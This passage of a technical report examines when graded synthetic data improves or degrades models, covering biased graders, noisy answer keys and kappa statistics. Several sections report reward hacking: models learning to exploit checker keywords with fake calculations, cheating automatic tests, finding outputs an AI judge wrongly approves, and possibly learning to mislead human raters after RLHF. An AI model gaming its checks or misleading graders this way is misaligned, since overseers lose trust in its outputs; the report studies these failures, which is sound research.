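Yi and colleagues built a theory around graders of this kind. The right answer to a question described by a list of numbers *x* is *x*·*θ*\*, plus some random noise. The grader believes that the coefficients are *θ*c instead of *θ*\*, and accepts an answer *y* if

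|*y* − *x*·*θ*c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *σ*c

Here *r* is the grader's tolerance, and *σ*c is an allowance for noise. The distance between *θ*c and *θ*\* is the grader's bias.

In the simplest case, a first model estimates a single unknown number, whose true value is 0, from 100 real observations with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error is 1/100, or 0.0100. The model then generates a very large number of observations around its estimate. The grader accepts those within 1 of the grader's belief about the number, and their average becomes the next estimate. Each round removes about 71% of the distance between the estimate and the grader's belief.

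The expected squared error falls to 0.0008 in one round if the grader's belief is correct, but the result is different if that belief is 0.12 too high.

| Round | Error from chance | Error from the grader's bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0072 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0121 | 0.0121 |
| Many | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

The first round improves the estimate, because the grader reduces variance by more than its bias adds to the error. By the second round, the estimate is worse than the one from the real observations. Generating more data doesn't help, because the remaining error is the square of the grader's bias.

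This grader is excellent by the usual measures. Suppose an observation counts as right if it lies within 1 of the true value. When the model's observations are centred on the truth, the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 9% of the wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.87. But every wrong observation it accepts is too high, and every right one it rejects is below the true value.

Yi and colleagues' proof that the model settles on the grader's belief also holds for many unknown numbers at once, provided the batches keep growing. A stricter grader makes the model settle faster but doesn't change where it settles. In the long run, then, grading helps only if the grader's belief is closer to the truth than the first model was, which is a much stronger requirement than being better than chance.

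A grader who checks for errors in only one direction does even worse. Yi and colleagues show that if the grader rejects answers above some limit but none below it, the estimate drifts downwards without bound. Real answers have practical limits, but a pharmacist who rejected only doses that were too high could still push a model towards doses that were too low.

### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

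To test the theory, Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits. An automatic checker scored each generated image on how real it looked, and the next generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score means better images.

After 40 rounds, the best run had an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, quality fell severely.

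The improvement came from the strongest checker's training on all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the first generator had used. The checker's verdicts passed on some of what it had learned. With checkers trained on fewer real images, performance plateaued early or declined. When the first generator had also trained on all 60,000 images, checking prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID.

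The negative ELBO, which reflects how well a generator accounts for real images and is also better when lower, showed the reversal that the theory predicts. It improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending near 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The checker favored sharp digits but did nothing to preserve variety, and it rejected unusual digits too often. FID kept improving while the negative ELBO got worse, so anyone who watched only FID would have missed the problem.

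The theory assumes a grader who never changes, and in a conference poster Yi and colleagues list changing graders as future work. But a person who grades thousands of a model's answers may come to share its mistakes, and then the grader's belief no longer keeps the model from drifting.

### Why strict grading needs varied answers

Sheen and Zhou's checker accepts any answer within a tolerance *δ* of the truth, so it has no such bias. Success still depends on how varied the model's answers are.

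If a model always gives the same answer to a question, and that answer is off by more than *δ*, the checker rejects it every time. The training data then contains only questions the model already answers well, and it learns little from them. If the answers vary, some will be closer to the truth than the model's typical answer, and the checker can pick those out.

How much of the first model's error remains after one round depends on *δ*/*τ*, where *τ* is the amount of random variation the developer adds to the answers. With enough accepted answers, and variation that is not too small compared with the first model's error, one round multiplies the squared error inherited from that model by a factor of order (*δ*/*τ*)⁴. The single-number example above also follows a fourth-power rule. When the grader's tolerance is a small fraction *w* of the standard deviation, each round leaves about *w*²/3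 of the distance to the grader's belief, and so about *w*⁴/9 of the squared distance.

The proof that this error shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds assumes that *δ* is small enough compared with *τ* and that training updates all of the model's parameters. Sheen and Zhou also prove a lower bound showing that the initial error cannot fall quickly when *δ* is large compared with *τ*. But too much variation also hurts, because it makes the accepted data noisier or leaves fewer answers to accept. In their simulations, the error was lowest at an intermediate level of variation.

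Stricter checking can backfire when developers update only some of a model's parameters, which they often do to save computing power. The frozen parameters keep their old errors, which add noise when the others are trained. A stricter check, meaning a smaller *δ*, reduces the noise in the accepted answers but leaves fewer answers to average out the noise from the frozen parameters. One part of the error is proportional to *δ* and another to 1/*δ*. They balance when *δ* is about √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of frozen parameters and *n* is the number of real examples behind the first model. With 10 frozen parameters and 2,000 real examples, that is about 0.07, and reducing *δ* below that increases the error even though the checker never makes a mistake.

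### How much weak outside data can do

Grading cannot help with a question the model never answers correctly. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a poor source of outside answers can supply the missing correct ones.

In each round of the procedure, the model makes *k* attempts at every question. A perfect checker finds the right answers, which join a growing training set. Questions the model got wrong on every attempt go to an outside source, such as a person, whose answers join the set whether right or wrong. The source only has to be right on a fraction *β* of whatever questions it receives.

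The final model then has an error rate of at most *ε*, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*T*, if the number of rounds *T* and the number of attempts *k* satisfy

*T* ≥ ln(2/*ε*)/*β* + 2*α*/(*βε*) + 1

*k* ≥ (2 ln *T* + ln *N*)/*β*

where *N* is the number of questions and *α* is the total weight of the outside answers added in each round. With 7,000 questions, an outside source that is right only 10% of the time, and both *ε* and *α* set at 5%, the guarantee needs 58 rounds and 170 attempts per question in each round.

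The wrong outside answers do no lasting harm because only right answers gain weight in the training set. Once the source gets a question right, the model gives that answer often enough for it to turn up among the *k* attempts. The checker confirms it, and it joins the training set again in almost every later round. Eventually its copies far outnumber the earlier wrong answers.

This result allows a weak outside source but assumes a perfect checker (*s* = 1 and *f* = 0), so it does not show that a weak grader is enough. Amin and colleagues leave imperfect checkers to future work. A wrongly accepted answer would enter the training set with full weight, and its question would not go to the outside source in that round.

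The source must also keep answering a fraction *β* of the questions correctly, even when only the hardest remain. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people who write answers from scratch might not manage this, and suggest that people could instead fix the improving model's nearly correct answers.

In their experiments, they trained Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, on school mathematics and short Python tasks. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

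| Training | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Five rounds on unchecked answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds on checked answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Five rounds on checked and outside answers | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |

Checking made most of the difference. Outside answers added a good deal in mathematics but almost nothing in Python, which had only 374 training problems. These answers came from the original Gemma model, not from people. The researchers gave the model many extra attempts and used an answer key to find the correct ones. Answers from people without an answer key might help more or less.

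### What each theorem assumes about the model

The results disagree less than they appear to, because they describe different graders and different ways of learning.

| Result | Grader | How the model learns | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Makes random mistakes | Follows the majority | At the truth, if most accepted answers are right |
| Rad and colleagues | Makes random mistakes, with *J* above zero | Favours answers with above-average rewards | At the truth, if there is no penalty for change |
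| Amin and colleagues | Makes no mistakes | Copies its data exactly | Close to the truth, with some outside help |
| Sheen and Zhou | Knows the truth, within a tolerance | Fits an average trend | Near the truth, apart from sampling error |
| Yi and colleagues | Has a fixed, possibly wrong belief | Fits an average trend | At the grader's belief |

Much of the difference comes from the carry-over factor *a*. A model that follows the majority ignores a minority of wrong answers, so *a* and *R* are both close to 0, almost regardless of what the grader does. A model that copies its data has an *a* of 1, so any grader who is better than chance can stop errors from growing. None of these theorems covers a model whose *a* is above 1 even when most of its data are right, which is the case where a better-than-chance grader can still fail.

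A low *a* does not solve the separate problem of bias. All the experiments used automatic checkers or simulated mistakes, so applying their results to people requires a guess about how people make mistakes. A tired grader's careless slips may be close to random. Mistakes that come from a grader's outdated training or a shared misconception are more like a fixed belief, and more data will only teach a model those mistakes more precisely.

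A model that learns to give the most common answer in its training data can make mistakes worse when the grader doesn't catch them. Suppose a model gives outdated advice in 60% of its answers about some treatment, and a grader who learned the same advice accepts old and new answers equally often. Then 60% of the accepted answers are still outdated. A model trained to match the proportions in that data would stay at 60%, but one that always gives the most common answer would give the outdated advice every time.

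## Errors that follow a pattern and errors that models learn to exploit

The more optimistic theorems assume that a grader's mistakes are random and occur at the same rate in every generation. Both assumptions are doubtful. If the mistakes follow a pattern, that can cause the error rate to change from one generation to the next.

Researchers who train software on human judgments have long worried about the first assumption. Many computational linguists used to treat a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee that hand-labelled data were good enough. Kappa measures agreement between two people beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Reidsma and Carletta tested this rule by simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), which let them compare the labels with the truth.

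Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and varied how closely the feature predicted the label. A simulated annotator then relabelled the items and made some mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the relabelled items and scored it twice on the other 1,000, once against the annotator's labels and once against the true ones. They used 200 versions of the annotator's labels, with kappas from 0 to 1.

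When the mistakes were random, the network scored better against the true labels than against the annotator's. It could ignore the noise even at very low kappas, because the noise contained no pattern to learn. Suppose an annotator mislabels 40% of the items of one type and spreads the mistakes evenly over the other four labels. Each wrong label gets 10% of the items, so the right label, with 60%, is still by far the most common.

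The results were different when the annotator overused one label. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of an annotator who has to decide whether each "yeah" in a conversation expresses agreement or only shows that someone is listening, and who chooses one of the two too often. The network learned this habit along with the real pattern, and because the test labels contained the same habit, its measured score could be higher than its true score. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, the score was inflated only at kappas below about 0.55. With weaker relationships this happened at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers in the field considered tolerable, and with the weakest it could happen above 0.8.

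Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such habits by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and checking whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. If the mistakes are random, the labels shouldn't predict each other. This test doesn't work for accept-or-reject verdicts, because whenever two graders disagree, one has accepted and the other has rejected, so each verdict perfectly predicts the other. A developer would instead have to check whether the disagreements cluster around certain topics or kinds of mistake, though this would still miss mistakes that both graders make.

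### A good grader with one blind spot

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong. Nine-tenths of the wrong answers are slips, which the grader usually catches, so their *f* is 0.05. The other tenth come from a misconception the grader shares, so their *f* is 0.95. The average *f* is 0.14. If *s* is 0.9 and *a* is 1.2, the average *R* is 1.2 × 0.14/0.9, or 0.19, and errors should die out quickly.

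For the shared misconception, however, *R* is 1.2 × 0.95/0.9, or 1.27. The table uses the exact odds rule for both kinds of error and assumes that no new errors arise.

| Generation | Slips | Shared misconception | All errors | Average *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.95 |
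| 10 | 0.0% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 0.95 |

For two generations, grading seems to work very well. By the tenth, the model makes more errors than it did at the start, and the grader accepts 95% of them. A developer who estimated the error share with the same grader would hardly notice the increase.

The average *f* rises from 0.14 to 0.95 even though the grader hasn't changed. Grading removes the errors the grader can catch, so the remaining errors are mostly ones it misses. A false acceptance rate measured on the first batch is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the third. It would also mislead a developer about how much human-written material to mix in. Going by the average *R*, none is needed, but stopping the misconception from growing takes more than 21%.

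### Delay, plateau or collapse

In this example the model passes on the misconception without being rewarded for the grader's approval. Reinforcement learning makes approved answers more likely, so a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker approves.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program that knew the right answers checked the models' answers, and the researchers deliberately made some of its verdicts wrong. Training lasted 500 steps, and the program graded 256 answers in each. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on new problems. Before training, their accuracy was 20.6% and 16.2%.

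| The checker's mistakes | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
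| Accepts anything that contains keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random mistakes mostly delayed learning, although OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. False rejections that followed a pattern did little harm in these tests because the models learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

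False acceptances that followed a pattern did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the false acceptance rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer was then rewarded, so the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy levelled off. With keyword B, the models ended up far worse than before training.

The two keywords had different effects because they were associated with different ways of answering. Models that learned to use keyword A still worked through most problems correctly. Keyword B tended to appear alongside a fake calculation with an invented result, so rewarding the keyword spread that habit too. To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a checker that accepted anything containing a particular phrase. Common phrases that tended to appear in worse-than-average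 answers led to collapse, while those that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases linked to worse answers mostly disappeared without doing harm.

The checker's initial error rates did not predict these outcomes. One phrase that caused a collapse appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's answers before training. The checker accepted every right answer and initially accepted at most about 15% of wrong ones, so its *J* started at about 0.85 or higher. That would be excellent for a checker whose mistakes were random, but after training the model was right about 2% of the time.

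The researchers also narrowed the near-miss rule so that the checker accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because all of the checker's mistakes pushed the model in the same direction.

These were small models on a simple task, though a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same three outcomes. Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses in which nobody had tampered with the checkers. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), Li, Wu and Liu used a language model to judge mathematics answers, and five of ten training runs collapsed when the model in training found outputs that the judge wrongly approved. Retraining the judge on such outputs prevented the collapses, but a new search found other outputs that the retrained judges still accepted 9% to 31%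 of the time.

A few bad items in synthetic data can also lead a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), also covered by Gupta and Joshi, Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on solutions written by another model, only 1.2% of which cheated the automatic tests. When reinforcement learning followed, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

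### Would people be exploited in the same way?

All of these checkers were programs or models. There are two reasons to expect slower damage when people filter a dataset.

People are inconsistent, so a weakness that works on only some graders, or only on tired ones, may be too unreliable for a model to learn to exploit. Egashira and colleagues' checker originally accepted keyword B every time. When they changed it to accept the keyword only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. When it accepted the keyword 80% of the time, the models learned much more slowly but did not fully collapse.

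Filtering also applies much weaker pressure. If a model copies the proportions in its data (*a* = 1), a type of wrong answer that always passes grows by a factor of only 1/*s* per generation, or 1.11 when *s* is 0.9. After ten generations, it is about three times as common.

This protection disappears if a developer uses the human verdicts as rewards. The near-miss pattern became dominant after about 50 steps, or 12,800 verdicts. The 160 physicians who reviewed Ding and colleagues' medical data would have given that many verdicts in less than two days.

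Occasional access to a better grader might help. When Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect checker for one step in ten, the models that had levelled off mostly recovered and learned with some delay. They had to use the perfect checker in every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct work. The equivalent for human grading would be an expert review of some batches. The experiment suggests this could correct a mild bias but might not be enough when the rewarded habit ruins the answers.

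### Wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute other researchers' claim that reinforcement learning can tolerate a great deal of error. Shao and colleagues had trained a mathematics model with an answer key that was supposed to be 100% wrong, and reported accuracy within 5% of what a correct key produced. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some of the "wrong" answers were the correct ones written differently.

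After a fuller check, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset and kept 12,769 problems whose answers were actually wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. When trained on the wrong answers, it scored 9.0 points lower on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two sets of contest problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

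The wrong answers in this answer key were the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model already tended to give them. It earned 149% more reward when graded against this key than against the correct one. A human grader who shares a model's misconceptions would reward its mistakes in much the same way.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is more relevant to human checking because it used real human mistakes. It drew on BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries written by annotators. For a random sample of 600 pairs, one researcher corrected each query and another verified the correction. They found mistakes in 372 pairs, or 62%. Zhu and Kang then trained five models on the original sample and on the corrected one. On a separately corrected test set, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample. A training method designed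 to compensate for such errors didn't reliably help. But these annotators wrote the answers themselves, and people who only accept or reject answers may make different mistakes.

The studies that Zhu and Kang dispute include one by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the verdicts on a random selection of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on the 500-problem set when the verdicts on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Gupta and Joshi think both results can be right. Random reversals have no common direction and largely cancel out, while wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes reinforce them. This explanation fits the evidence from Egashira and colleagues, who compared random and patterned mistakes on the same task.

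Random errors can still do harm. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model collapsed when the verdicts on only 30% of questions were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, whereas reversing all the verdicts on up to 15% of questions lowered them by less than 2. This is probably because this kind of training compares several answers to the same question. If the model gets them all right, reversing every verdict leaves them rated equally and teaches it nothing, but reversing one verdict makes a right answer look worse than the others.

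Zhu and Kang's most damaging answer key consisted of random numbers, and training with it left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before. A random number is almost never the right answer, so a checker using this key rejected nearly every right answer and occasionally accepted a wrong one, which put its *J* slightly below zero. This result is therefore consistent with the simulations in which random errors cancel.

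The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family. Some of the test problems may have been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem in the 500-problem set, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Zhu and Kang partly addressed this by including problems from contests held after the model's last update, and their database experiment used other models and a different task.

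### Judges with 81% and 92% accuracy

Gupta and Joshi also report that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. This looks like a direct answer to how accurate a checker must be.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *VerifyBench*. They built a test of 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, as checked by people. They then trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using checkers with different scores on this test. Four of the checkers were language models, with accuracies of 61%, 81%, 92% and 95%. The cut-offs are the scores of the middle two. None of the four scored between 81% and 92%, so the experiment cannot show where in that range the change occurs, or whether accuracy alone determines it.

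Half of the test answers were right, so a judge's accuracy is the average of *s* and 1 − *f*, and *J* is twice the accuracy minus one. This gives a *J* of about 0.62 for the 81% judge and about 0.84 for the 92% judge. A judge with a *J* of 0.62 should have improved the model if its mistakes were random and as common in training as on the test. Yan and colleagues blame biased rewards for the decline. The judge may also have been less accurate on the training answers than on the test. Its accuracy was only 51.5% on a harder test of answers on which other judges disagreed.

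These numbers call for especially careful use when graders have no answer key, because the judges in this experiment could see the correct answer and only had to compare. When Yan and colleagues took the correct answers away, the judge that had scored 92% fell to 74%, and the one that had scored 81% fell to 62%. None of the twelve judges they tested this way scored much above 80%.

Yan and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the loop of generating, grading and retraining. One model wrote 64 answers to each training question, several checkers filtered them, and a second model trained on the accepted answers. The data filtered by the 95% judge produced a better model than the data filtered by a 73% judge. The test covered only one round, so it shows that better grading helps but not whether errors would have grown over further rounds.

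### A rough estimate of the carry-over factor

Some of these experiments allow a rough estimate of *a*, the carry-over factor. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, an answer key with 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across five tests, and one with 100% wrong answers lowered it by 9.8 points. Dividing the loss by the share of wrong answers gives an *a* of 0.15 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

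The last row of the table uses the phrase that appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's answers. About 16% of the untrained model's answers were right, so wrong answers made up at most 44% of those the checker accepted at the start. After training, the model was about 91 percentage points less accurate than one trained with a perfect checker.

| Source of wrong items | Share wrong | Accuracy lost | Implied *a* |
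|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own mistakes, in mathematics | 10% | 1.5 points | 0.15 |
| The model's own mistakes, in mathematics | 100% | 9.8 points | 0.10 |
| Human mistakes, in database queries | 62% | 5.7–12.1 points | 0.09–0.20 |
| A phrase the checker always accepts, in arithmetic | 44% at most | about 91 points | 2 or more |

If *a* never exceeded 0.2, human checking could not fail in the way this report examines. With *s* at 0.9, *R* would be at most 0.22 even if the graders accepted every wrong item.

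There are good reasons not to rely on the low figures. They come from reinforcement learning, where a wrong answer key has an effect only if the model happens to give the same wrong answer. A model that trains directly on wrong answers copies them, which could make *a* much higher. The tests also used new questions, so they measured general loss of skill and could miss a specific error, such as a wrong drug dose that the model repeats in many answers. Finally, these models already knew a good deal of mathematics, and the training was short.

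The high figure has a different problem, because a whole reinforcement learning run counts as one generation in the table even though it contains hundreds of rounds of answering and grading. The value of *a* for each round would be much lower.

The estimates suggest that no single *a* describes a model. It seems to be low for scattered mistakes, or for wrong answers that the model can't learn to get more reward from, and high for mistakes that a checker reliably rewards. The mathematics results also don't suggest that small amounts of error are harmless. Accuracy fell at every level of error that Zhu and Kang tested, and the first 10% of wrong answers lowered accuracy more per percentage point than the rest. But a loss of 1.5 points is small enough that chance could explain part of that difference.

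### When better models make less obvious mistakes

The false acceptance rate can also rise without exploitation, because better models make mistakes that are harder to see. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer the same questions and then judge one another's answers without an answer key. In the result cited earlier, which used mathematics questions, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong model, Qwen3-32B.

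Zhou and colleagues used only questions that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong model did not simply face harder questions. The checker and the strong model both belong to the Qwen family, so they may share some mistakes, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend in mathematics and two other fields.

The researchers also found that weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A human grader who checks whether each step follows from the last could easily approve such an answer.

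A higher *f* does not necessarily make the training data worse, because better models make fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model is wrong half the time, the strong model is wrong a tenth of the time, and *s* is 0.9 for both. After grading, 26% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 9.3% of the strong model's. The strong model's data are still much cleaner, but grading has barely improved them, so this grader can do little to stop errors if they start to grow.

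A weaker model is sometimes nearly as good as a stronger one when a good checker filters the answers of both. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

This experiment compared different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that it is still a hypothesis that the result applies to a single model in training. But they cite one study that tracked a judge's mistakes during training. In *Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues trained models to satisfy lists of medical criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, there was no such trend.

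### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

The best-known study of this effect in people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program.

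After RLHF, people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were not necessarily more accurate. Wen and colleagues reported that the participants' false acceptance rate rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. Their overall error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, which is close to guessing if right and wrong programs are equally common. A similar rise in *f*, from 0.20 to 0.44, would raise *R* from 0.44 to 0.98 for a grader with *s* at 0.9 and a model with *a* at 2. That is almost the point at which errors begin to grow.

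However, serious doubt has been cast on these numbers by a follow-up from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the study's code and argue that these made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, which may explain much of the evidence. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims.

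The size of the effect in people is therefore unknown. The critique does not dispute that training a model on human approval rewards any answer people approve, including a wrong one. Time pressure would probably strengthen this incentive. The participants had at least three minutes for each answer, while Ding and colleagues' physicians, at about 65 approvals in an eight-hour day, would have had about seven minutes for each answer and its reasoning.

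## What agreement between graders shows about their accuracy

Whether errors grow depends on *s* and *f*, but developers rarely know either rate. Counting a grader's false acceptances requires knowing which items are wrong, which is what the grader was supposed to find out. Developers can much more easily give the same items to two graders and count how often their verdicts match. Agreement has therefore long been the standard evidence that hand-labelled data are good, even though two graders can agree and both be wrong.

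### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose the grader from the earlier examples, with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20, and a second grader with the same rates both grade the same 1,000 items, 800 of which are right. Suppose also that their mistakes are conditionally independent, meaning that among the right items, one grader's verdict gives no information about the other's, and the same holds among the wrong items. Both graders then accept 0.9 × 0.9 of the right items and 0.2 × 0.2 of the wrong ones, or 648 + 8 = 656 items. The same method gives the other cells.

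| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 656 | 104 | 760 |
| First grader rejects | 104 | 136 | 240 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the verdicts match, here (656 + 136)/1,000, or 79.2%.

Some of those matches would occur by chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio describe two people who each put 95% of items into one category. They would agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Two graders who each approved 95% of a batch without reading it would agree more often than the careful graders in the table.

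Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this luck. Each grader in the table accepts 76% of items, so unrelated verdicts would match on 0.76² + 0.24², or 63.5%, of them. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.792 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.43

The two graders who approve without reading get a kappa of zero.

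Fleiss' kappa handles more than two graders by averaging agreement over all pairs and calculating chance agreement from everyone's pooled verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha, which Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed as the standard measure, counts disagreements instead of agreements, so it can treat a near miss on a rating scale as a small disagreement. It can also handle items that some graders skipped. Gwet's AC1 assumes that graders guess on only some items, which makes its estimate of chance agreement much lower than kappa's when nearly every item gets the same verdict.

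### Where the cut-offs came from

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their example, a study in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

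Computational linguists more often use 0.67 and 0.8. Artstein and Poesio trace these numbers to Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis, where researchers code texts to draw conclusions about them. Krippendorff counted values above 0.8 as reliable and allowed only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. An influential 1996 article by Jean Carletta brought both numbers into computational linguistics. Krippendorff had been cautious about 0.67, and in 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

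None of these cut-offs came from measuring how labels affect a model trained on them. Reidsma and Carletta simulated that effect and found that even a kappa of 0.8 didn't guarantee a good model. A low kappa doesn't rule out a good model either. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who followed the same rule with a lot of random noise. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.16, but a model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached a kappa of about 0.35 with them, because it learned the rule without the noise.

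The cut-offs also exclude much ordinary work. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) reports typical agreement values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic, and 0.3 to 0.5 for comparing which of two products users prefer. People who grade the tone or helpfulness of a model's answers would probably agree no more closely. According to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), the cut-offs are still not universally accepted, and many papers that introduce datasets report kappa without considering how unbalanced the labels are.

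### From kappa to accuracy

If two graders are equally good and conditionally independent, there is an exact link between kappa and Youden's *J*. Let *p* be the share of right items and *q* the share that each grader accepts, so *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Both graders accept a share *ps*² + (1 − *p*)*f*² of the items. If their verdicts were unrelated, that share would be *q*². The difference is

*ps*² + (1 − *p*)*f*² − *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*²

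The graders also reject the same item more often than chance would predict, by the same amount, so agreement exceeds chance by 2*p*(1 − *p*)*J*². The largest possible excess is 1 − *q*² − (1 − *q*)², which equals 2*q*(1 − *q*). Dividing one by the other gives

kappa = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*² / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

The formula goes back at least to Kraemer (1979), who derived it for medical diagnoses in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*.

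Very different graders can have the same kappa. In the table below, 80% of the items are right, and each row describes a pair of graders with equal rates. The last column assumes a carry-over factor *a* of 2.

| *s* | *f* | Percent agreement | Kappa | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0 | 73% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 79% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 0.51 | 90% | 0.43 | 1.02 |

Kappa does not show whether graders stop every error or let errors grow. Percent agreement is misleading here, because the graders who accept half of the wrong items agree with each other most often. They never disagree about a right item, and right items make up most of the batch.

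A kappa cut-off therefore cannot stand in for a limit on *f*. Kraemer also worked out the highest kappa that two such graders can reach on any mix of right and wrong items. In this report's notation it is

(√(*s*(1 − *f*)) − √((1 − *s*)*f*))²

For *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20, the highest possible agreement is (√0.72 − √0.02)², or 0.50, when 57% of the items are right. These graders would fail a cut-off of 0.67 on any batch, even though errors die out under them when *a* is 2. Graders who accept every right item and 28% of the wrong ones would just pass the cut-off when 80% of items are right, but their *R* would be 1.4 if *a* were 5.

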